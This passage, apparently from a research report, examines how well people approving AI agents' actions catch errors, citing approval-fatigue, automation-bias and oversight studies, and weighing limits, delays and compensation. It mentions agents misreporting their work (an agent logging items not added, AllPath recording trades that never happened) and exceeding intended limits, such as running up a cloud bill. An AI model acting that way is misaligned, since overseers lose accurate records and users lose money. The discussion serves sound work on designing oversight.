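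The reviewer described in that post sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, so a reviewer built this way couldn't compare a payment with the invoice, and £41,800 might look as reasonable as £4,180. Ordinary code is better suited to that comparison. The reviewer would be more useful for actions that simple rules don't cover, such as an agent signing up for a cloud service during a repair.

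Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. A business choosing between auto mode and manual approval therefore needs to know whether its approvers check each action carefully.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval requests. Tired users read less carefully and often turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

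*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. A request to run a program called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the program could do anything. Some reports had both problems.

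In small interview and observation studies, developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people review requests less closely the more they receive in a session.

Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe if the approver's attention runs out, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and gets four wrong. Software picks out the 20 riskiest, which include three of the errors, and an alert approver catches two of those. If the approver has to review all 200 and catches only one error in ten, they will miss all four on most days. The result depends on how well the software picks, since 20 actions chosen at random would usually include none of the errors.

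### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

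| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist could see the mammogram, much as a biller might see the clinical note beside the proposed code. Showing people the evidence next to a suggestion is therefore not enough to make them use the evidence. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

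Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing two amounts, so the effect may be smaller for someone approving payments. Mammogram reading is more like medical coding, which also depends on judgement.

Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. A medical coding tool that gives a fluent reason for every diagnosis it adds could therefore make its mistakes harder to reject.

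### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), an experiment loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything become too quick to answer that nothing is there.

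This is a problem for anyone relying on approval, because approvers may catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. If approvers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors made by an agent that gets 10% of 10,000 payments wrong. With a better agent that gets 1% wrong, they would miss 30 of the 100 errors. The better agent would still be much safer overall, but the approvers would catch 70% of its errors instead of 84%. Real approvers would probably do worse with either agent, since checking an invoice takes longer than the second or two needed to find a tool in a picture.

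### People checking agents' actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software and were more like the ordinary users of a shopping agent. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

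The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. Some of their approvals may have been deliberate. 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%. The insurance and the lounge pass were each approved by roughly a third of participants, though nobody was spending real money.

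These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because each screen stated the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient, and because more than a third of the actions were unnecessary. A working finance agent would make far fewer mistakes, so 60% is probably too optimistic for someone approving their tenth batch of the week.

The errors were subtler in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that calculation gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed. Only three participants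 noticed, and none of them went on to find the right answer. On another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order when the basket contained only two. The participant believed the log, the same kind of mistake the approvers at Citibank had made when they trusted a description of the payment.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gaps are only suggestive. But people who missed errors often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, so a list of sensible steps can make a wrong result more convincing.

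Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. People using it found errors faster but were barely more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one using the old display. A company that judges its approval screen by speed and user satisfaction could easily adopt a display like this and believe it had made approval safer.

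### People choosing among AI-proposed codes

Two recent trials tested people who used AI to choose medical codes. In one, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 health workers coded 300 clinical notes, half of the time with a tool that suggested five to seven codes for each note. On longer notes they were right 67% of the time with the tool and 62% without it, and on shorter notes 70% and 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the tool improved accuracy, though it nearly halved the time spent on longer notes.

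The participants made the final decision on every code and still got about a third of them wrong. The reference answers came from one senior coder, who may also have made mistakes. The trial used fairly simple discharge notes and offered no extra money for a more expensive code, so it provides little evidence about upcoding.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week trial in which ten certified coders at a hospital in Taiwan worked faster with AI and kept the same accuracy. But the kinds of errors could change while overall accuracy stays the same, with the tool preventing some old errors and leading coders into new ones. If the new errors raise the bill more often than the old ones did, an insurer would pay more despite the unchanged accuracy.

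### Cigna's doctors

Real sign-offs are better evidence than experiments in one respect, because the signatures have consequences. But they are harder to learn from, because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch.

The lawsuit over batch denials at the insurer Cigna began with a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable, and flagged any mismatch. According to internal documents, the company's doctors rejected more than 300,000 of the flagged claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

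Former employees said Cigna's doctors didn't see patients' records. If so, the doctors couldn't have found errors however long they spent on each claim. Nick van Terheyden appealed the rejection of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, but an independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's medical record overturned it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals would reveal few of the mistakes.

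Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide whether care is necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He allowed some patients to pursue claims for breach of duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their claims for the benefits themselves and removed three patients whose cases hadn't gone through the software.

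Drozd ruled only on whether the case could continue, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider group, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

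### Lawyers who signed invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. Few checks are easier than confirming that a cited case exists, because a search for an invented case won't find it. Yet lawyers have signed many filings with citations that AI made up.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It contained 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the US, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). Many involve people representing themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October.

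Penalties have also grown. In 2023, two New York lawyers and their firm paid $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* puts the total in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, at $110,204.38 across two lawyers, most of it for the other side's legal fees. The court also dismissed the claims. ComplexDiscovery reports a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

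The count doesn't measure what share of invented citations lawyers catch, because a lawyer who finds one before filing deletes it. The increase may reflect wider use of AI or closer attention from judges. But the cases do show that a signature, a professional duty and the threat of a fine don't guarantee even a simple check.

A Delaware case is the closest parallel to a nominal approver. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared him because he had too little time to check the brief, but still found that he had broken the rules by signing it.

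### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts this. He argues that such policies can do harm because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. Officials and vendors can point to the person who approves each decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

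Green would replace this with checks on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Some recent evidence supports Green. In Yan's study, participants reported feeling highly in control whether they blocked 60% of the unnecessary actions or only 40%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual displays create "an illusion of accountability". Cigna's legal argument also fits Green's account, since the company defended its process by citing its doctors' role in it, though the doctors allegedly decided nothing. But the judge didn't accept that argument, so a signature doesn't always provide legal cover.

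Green's argument is strongest where the approver works for the organisation that benefits from mistakes. It is weaker for owners who approve their own payments, because they lose money if they miss an overcharge and have no one else to blame. A five-second check may be worth doing for a large payment even if it catches only one wrong payment in seven. But the owner might then skip a better safeguard, such as automatically comparing the payment with the invoice, because they think approval has dealt with the risk.

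Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he accepts that overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives, and proposes designing oversight on that assumption, with checks on the overseers as well as the AI. His disagreement with Green is partly practical, because if better design can help people catch many more errors, Green's objection applies mainly to carelessly designed approval steps. Three measures have enough evidence for a rough test.

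### Would fewer prompts help?

Yan's study compared asking users to approve every action with two arrangements that asked less often. In one, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones, which nobody had asked for. Users blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every request. Increasing the share of requests that are errors is therefore not always enough to help users catch more of them.

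In the other arrangement, people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but users blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the others did. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

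A session of 18 actions is too short to test approval fatigue well, so fewer prompts might help more over a working week. Hospitals provide some evidence of this. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared drug-interaction warnings at two hospitals, one of which ranked them by severity and interrupted doctors less for minor ones. Doctors there followed 29% of the moderately serious warnings, compared with 10% at the other hospital. These figures measure how often doctors followed warnings, not how often they caught errors, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

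*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that a single confirmation at the end of a long task wasn't enough, because users had to search the history from the beginning to find where the agent had gone wrong. If the task includes a payment, the money may also have left before the user checks.

### Entering key fields again

The evidence for independent re-entry is stronger. In *Preventing human error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of copying data from paper into a computer. One group entered the data once, a second entered it once and then compared the screen with the paper by eye, and a third entered everything twice while software flagged any differences. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than entering the data once.

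Most payment approvers check by eye. For a large payment, the approver could instead read the invoice and type the amount and the last four digits of the account number before seeing the agent's version. Software would then stop the payment if the approver's entries differed from the agent's. This works only if the approver uses the original invoice, because copying the figures from the agent's summary would also copy its errors.

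The same approach should reduce automation bias, because the approver has to form a view before seeing the suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the software simply showed them an explanation. But they also liked the designs less, which is one reason product designers might avoid them.

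Re-entering the data takes time, so it suits a few large payments better than 200 claims. It also can't catch an error already in the invoice, or a misunderstanding shared by everyone who enters the data, as happened at Citibank.

### Planting test errors

An organisation can also put fake errors among real requests to see whether approvers stop them. Airport security has done this for years by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Anthropic did the same in its study by swapping in a dangerous command.

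Planted errors might keep people alert by making errors less rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets in later periods when targets were rare. Several other methods they tried failed. The practice worked by making people more willing to report a target, so a finance department using this method should expect more false alarms too.

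Results outside the laboratory are less reassuring. In covert tests reported in 2015, US airport screeners failed to stop 67 of 70 mock weapons and explosives, even though planted images were already part of their routine. The images weren't enough to prevent these failures, but the tests don't show that they are useless, because the tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches by hand.

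The more dependable benefit of planting errors is that it measures how often approvers catch them. Suppose a firm plants 100 wrong payments over a year and the approver stops 60. The true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Neither Cigna nor the courts can give a comparable figure for doctors or lawyers. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because an approver who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss every duplicate invoice. The component that makes payments must also block the planted ones, so that the firm doesn't lose money when the approver misses one.

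If the approver stops only 14 of the 100, telling them to concentrate harder probably won't help much. The firm would do better to give them fewer payments to check, require re-entry for the largest, and have ordinary code compare the rest with their invoices.

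## When should an agent ask, and when are limits set in advance enough?

An agent should ask for approval when asking prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Four quantities go into that comparison:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
- *L* is the part of the loss that nobody could recover afterwards.
- *c* is the cost of asking, which includes the reviewer's time, any delay, and correct actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

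Without a review, the average loss is p × L. A reviewer who stops a share d of the wrong actions reduces it to p × (1 − d) × L, but the review costs c. The agent should therefore ask when the avoided loss, p × d × L, is greater than c.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) applied this idea to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz set the two cut-offs by comparing the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The cut-off for acting was higher when the user was busy and an unwanted calendar would be more annoying.

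LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answers were reliable. Someone approving a payment may not know that the account number is wrong, so a rule for payments needs d.

### A $40,000 transfer and a $30 purchase

Both examples use invented figures. Suppose a firm's agent prepares a $40,000 transfer to a supplier, and 0.5% of such transfers are wrong. The firm expects to recover $16,000 of a wrong transfer, so the unrecovered loss, L, is $24,000. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, review saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × $24,000, or $60, per transfer. A ten-minute review by a bookkeeper paid $60 an hour costs $10, so the agent should ask.

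Now suppose a consumer's agent orders a $30 phone case. The agent picks the wrong one 2% of the time, the user would catch half of those mistakes if asked to confirm, and returning the case costs $6 in postage. Asking therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $6, or 6 cents. But it takes 20 seconds of the user's time, worth about 17 cents at $30 an hour, so the agent should buy the case without asking.

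If the shop doesn't accept returns, L rises to $30 and asking saves 30 cents, which is more than it costs. A limit based only on price would treat the two phone cases alike.

The answer for the transfer depends heavily on d:

| Reviewer's catch rate (d) | Average saving from review | Saving after the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $108 | $98 |
| 50% | $60 | $50 |
| 13.6% | $16 | $6 |
| 5% | $6 | −$4 |

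The two lowest rates come from Anthropic's testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts, though a bookkeeper may well do better. With these figures, review is not worthwhile if d is below about 8%.

A transfer can still be risky when the result in the last column is negative. The average loss without review is $120, and a reviewer who catches 5% of errors only reduces it to $114, so the firm should look for a better check. If having the reviewer type in the amount and account number from the invoice raises d to 90% but doubles the cost to $20, the firm saves $88 on average instead of $50. If ordinary software compares every payment with its invoice and cuts p from 0.5% to 0.1%, it saves $96 per transfer without taking up anyone's attention. A reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors then saves only $12, barely more than the $10 cost of the review.

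### What the averages leave out

A review can be worth doing even if it costs slightly more than it saves on average, because it may prevent a loss the payer couldn't survive. For example, a firm with $20,000 in reserve should review a payment that could cost it $24,000.

The rule also gives the wrong answer if L includes only the business's own losses. A business that ignores the harm to other people from its false payment demands will conclude that its agent never needs to ask.

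A single value of p is also too crude, because the chance of an error varies between payments. It might be 0.1% for a supplier the firm has paid every month for years and 5% for one whose bank details changed last week. With the other figures unchanged, review would save $12 in the first case and $600 in the second. An agent that asks only about changed details, new payees and unusual amounts would therefore keep much of the benefit with far fewer prompts.

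Having fewer prompts matters because each one takes attention that the reviewer could give to another. Suppose the bookkeeper also approves 50 small purchases a week, each like the phone case, and so catches 40% of errors in the weekly $40,000 transfer instead of 50%. Approving the small purchases saves $3 a week, but the additional missed errors in the transfer cost $12.

### Ten thousand claims with the same fault

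The rule works poorly for systematic errors if someone applies it to one item at a time. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 healthcare claims, 5% of them are faulty, and a reviewer spots 60% of the faulty claims they see. The clinic would repay any overcharge, but correcting a claim after submission costs it $15 in staff time. Reviewing one claim then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $15, or 45 cents. Two minutes of a biller's time at $30 an hour costs $1, so it seems that nobody should read any claims. (The calculation leaves out legal penalties, which could change the answer.)

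But if one faulty setting caused all 500 errors, finding a single faulty claim can lead the clinic to the other 499. A reviewer can usually find one by checking a random sample of only 100 claims. Each sampled claim has a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of being faulty and being caught by the reviewer, so the chance of catching at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| | Read all 10,000, rejecting faulty claims one by one | Hold the batch and read a random 100 |
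|---|---|---|
| Reading time at two minutes a claim | 333 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Faulty claims submitted, on average | 200 | About 24 |

The figure of 24 depends on the clinic tracing and correcting all the other faulty claims whenever the sample reveals one. If the sample misses the fault, which happens about one time in 20, all 500 faulty claims go out. A biller who read every claim and also looked for a common cause would do even better, but few clinics can spare the 333 hours that would take.

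The comparison depends on the clinic holding the whole batch until the check is complete. Software should freeze the claims and choose the sample at random, because the agent might pick the claims it was surest about. While the reviewer reads the sample, software compares the batch's totals and mix of codes with those of earlier batches. If the reviewer finds a faulty claim, the clinic keeps holding the batch while someone looks for the cause, corrects every claim it affected and draws a new sample.

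The totals are necessary because a sample usually misses rare errors. If one claim in the batch has three extra zeros, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it, but software can find it at once by listing the largest charges.

Holding claims for a day is cheap, since insurers take days or weeks to pay anyway. If the 10,000 claims are worth $1.5 million and the clinic borrows at 5% a year, one day's delay costs about $205. Payroll leaves less room for delay because employees need their wages on the agreed day. A firm can still sample a payroll batch, but the agent has to prepare it early enough to leave time for corrections.

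### When the 95% figure is wrong

The calculation assumes the reviewer has a separate 60% chance of spotting each faulty claim. This may be badly wrong for a systematic error, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise the fault in one claim probably won't recognise it in the next. Suppose 60% of reviewers always recognise this fault and 40% never do. The sample will almost certainly contain a faulty claim, but the chance that the reviewer notices one drops from 95% to about 60%. Reading more claims barely helps, while a second reviewer with different training or a clinician who remembers the patient would help more.

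The result also depends on how common the fault is. If it affects 0.5% of claims instead of 5%, the clinic has only about a 26% chance of finding it in a sample of 100, and would need to read about 1,000 claims to raise that chance back to 95%. If the fault might affect only one doctor's claims, the clinic could check a few from every doctor instead of sampling at random from all claims.

These safeguards don't help if managers release the batch anyway. Continuum had a list of 890 suspect claims but still took two years to repay the ones billed in error.

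### Should people approve every purchase?

Consumers make smaller payments than businesses, and people still disagree about how long consumers' agents should keep asking for approval. For now, ChatGPT Wallet requires approval of every purchase, but OpenAI said it expects users to be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Visa also expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first (Fortune, 2026).

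Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that approval of every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that always has to ask is only a faster checkout button.

Wagman doesn't think a spending limit can replace human confirmation. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the limit, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman therefore wants mandates to record the user's intent as well: their priorities, the compromises they would accept, and when the agent must ask, such as before buying anything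 nonrefundable.

That last condition is an approval step. Suppose the flights cost $1,800, the agent gets the dates wrong 3% of the time and the user would notice 70% of those errors. Asking saves about $38 on average and takes perhaps a minute of the user's attention. Wagman's argument is therefore much stronger for phone cases than for flights, and the proposed mandate already makes that distinction.

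Recording intent is also difficult. Software can't easily check whether a hotel is "close to the beach" or tickets are "near the main stage", and many people don't know which compromises they would accept until they see the options. A family that asked for a hotel within a 10-minute walk might happily take a nicer one 15 minutes away, and showing them both would be easier than writing a longer mandate.

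### The case for continuing to ask

The best argument for keeping user approval is that users may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, as CBA, a trade group for US banks, warns. CERRE, a European think tank, argues that consumers have little reason to trust an agent's decisions until the law settles who is liable. Wagman also wants liability rules, such as one that makes whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. Until such rules exist, a user who bears the loss has good reason to want to see a purchase before the agent makes it.

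In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that people who keep delegating may become less able to notice errors unless agents have clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override them. It also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", since the company behind it could steer users towards products that earn the company more money. Asking users to approve each purchase only partly protects them from this, because they may not see the cheaper products the agent passed over.

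In a case study of an agent that switches providers and buys things for a consumer, the CMA calls for mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst. It does not recommend approval for every purchase, and it sees benefits in agents that keep looking for better deals without asking the consumer to decide each time.

Confirming only high-risk actions is more sensible than confirming everything or nothing, but it requires knowing roughly how often the agent is wrong. That is a reason to start with approval for every purchase and relax it as evidence accumulates. As with OpenAI's confirmation tests, it takes about 300 purchases in a row with no errors found to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, or about 600 if the user catches only half of the errors. At one grocery order a week, even 300 would take nearly six years, so most users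 will have to rely on error rates measured by someone else. Providers could help by publishing those rates separately for groceries, travel and other kinds of purchase.

British law may soon allow more delegation. The Treasury's *Modernising payment services consultation* aims to support payments by agents while managing the risks to consumers and businesses. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it asks whether the existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability still work when an agent pays. A&O Shearman reports that the government has already decided to revoke the current strong customer authentication requirements so that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, can write rules that focus more on outcomes.

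### Limits, delays and compensation

Users who stop approving each purchase can protect themselves in other ways, each of which lets some errors through.

| Arrangement | How it reduces the loss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Standing limits | Software refuses purchases outside conditions the user set in advance | Wrong purchases that meet the conditions |
| Delay with a right to cancel | People and software have time to stop a payment | Errors that nobody notices before the deadline |
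| Escrow or compensation | The user gets money back after a failure | The error itself, and any harm that money can't repair |

Users can already set standing limits on PayBox, a wallet for AI agents from the payments company MoonPay. They can restrict it to purchases under $100 or require a notice before any purchase, according to Fortune (2026).

A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent allowed to spend up to $100 at a time could spend $4,950 by making 50 purchases of $99. Adding a monthly cap of $300 to the agent's wallet limits what it can spend from that wallet in a month. The cap doesn't depend on the user's attention, which fades after many approval prompts. A firm cap on new commitments as well as payments would have stopped the agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill.

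Standing limits are also useful when waiting for approval could mean losing the purchase. If concert tickets go on sale at 3 a.m. and sell out within minutes, an agent that waits for approval while the user sleeps will miss them. The cost c then includes the loss of the tickets, and a limit on their price, number and date is better than a confirmation screen. AP2's user-absent mode exists for this situation.

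With a delay, the agent schedules the payment and tells the user, who can cancel before a deadline. Unlike with a confirmation gate, the payment goes out if the user does nothing. Suppose the bookkeeper opens 40% of notices in time and catches half of the errors in those. The delay then catches 20% of errors, and on the $40,000 transfer it saves $24 on average instead of $60. Large transfers should therefore still require the user's explicit approval.

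A delay helps more when someone or something uses the time, for instance to check the payment against invoices or look into a suspicious payee. UK payment firms can already delay suspected fraudulent payments by up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman. But a delay can't help with purchases that must be made immediately, such as the concert tickets.

### Paying users back

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compensation system called the Agentic Risk Standard. In one example, a user's assistant hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job properly.

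Escrow protects the fee but not the $10, which the hired agent needs before anyone can judge its work. Andy can buy insurance for this from an underwriter, who charges a premium of 20 cents and requires the agent's provider to deposit $1 as security. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter compensates Andy up to an agreed limit, and the provider can lose its deposit. If Andy declines the insurance, he has to sign a statement accepting the whole risk before any money moves.

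When an assistant acts for a user, releasing the money requires approval from the assistant and from either the user or the underwriter, so an underwriter can approve in the user's place. One advantage is that the underwriter loses money if it approves a bad transaction, whereas Cigna's doctors were reviewing claims that their own employer would have to pay unless they denied them.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium only matched the expected payout, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When the premium was doubled, users bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These losses exclude the premiums users paid, so the 61% and 24% reductions overstate how much better off users would be.

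Users bought cover most often when the underwriter was worst at assessing risk. In a simulation where it recognised none of the real risk, premiums were so low that users bought cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost 67,483 in the simulation's units. A real underwriter with such losses would stop paying claims, so wide adoption is poor evidence that a compensation scheme is sound.

The simulation used no actual AI agents, and its failure rates were assumptions. Hua and colleagues say the hard part is estimating how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) quotes Hua's case for trying: "probability is not a guarantee." Some protection is already on the market. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, American Express launched the first agent purchase protection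 from a card network in April 2026.

Compensation can also weaken the reason to check. Suppose a firm insures its $40,000 transfers and pays only the first $500 of any loss. Each review then saves the firm $1.25 on average but costs $10, so the firm would stop reviewing, even though a wrong transfer would still cost the firm and its insurer $24,000 together. An insurer would therefore probably cover large transfers only if the firm reviewed them. Similarly, Choice Escrow's bank offered dual approval and escaped liability when the company declined it.

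### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent of the same name that traded shares and options for seven and a half weeks at live market prices with imaginary money. Software watches the market and trades when a rule applies, for instance selling if a share falls below a set price. Each night a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the rules. The study mainly compared running the agent with and without human approval of these changes to its standing limits, and only 12 individual orders went to a person.

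| Changes proposed by the nightly review | With approval, 11–27 August | Without approval, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by a person | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by software checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time until decided or applied | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |

The second period was longer and included a second account from mid-September, which produced 24 of the 56 changes.

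After chip shares had risen, Zhang rejected two proposals to buy them near the current price, believing that they rise and fall in cycles and that the price would come down again. Both proposals were correctly written and within the rules, so there was no reason for the software to block them. The paper doesn't report whether the rejections saved or lost money.

In the second period, the agent added 19 rules on its own, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, typically eight days after they were added. Four of the 11 were the same rule applied to four strategies, so they probably reflect a single decision. Zhang also notes that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong. Still, turning off approval seems to have postponed much of the human review rather than ended it. The delay did little harm here because the money was imaginary. A firm that found a wrong supplier payment after eight days would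 usually be too late to reverse it through the ACH network, which allows five banking days.

Some of the most serious faults did not involve approving changes. Four strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, so the software wasn't monitoring them and their stop-loss rules, which sell a falling share to limit the loss, were inactive. Every page showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system sent replies without order numbers, and AllPath recorded trades that had never happened. Zhang found both faults by hand, which is another reason to check an agent's records against the outside world.

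These results can't show which arrangement is safer. Zhang was both the operator and the paper's first author, the market changed between the two periods, and the paper doesn't report the account's returns. People may also be more careful, or more nervous, with real money.

The case is more useful for showing how standing limits fail. One strategy was supposed to cap Nvidia shares at 12% of the account, but someone had entered the cap as 12 instead of 0.12. The software read it as 1,200%, so the cap could never take effect. The agent's own nightly review found the error, and Zhang approved the correction. Anyone who sets a limit for an agent should first test it by attempting a purchase that would exceed it.

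AllPath's nightly review also can't change which trades need approval or turn off the monitoring of a strategy. A shopping agent needs the same restriction, because a spending cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise it. If AllPath's account falls too far below its peak, the agent's rule changes need approval again until a person resets the system. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard is untested, but a shopping agent could have a similar one. For example, it could go back to asking about everything after two wrong purchases in a month.
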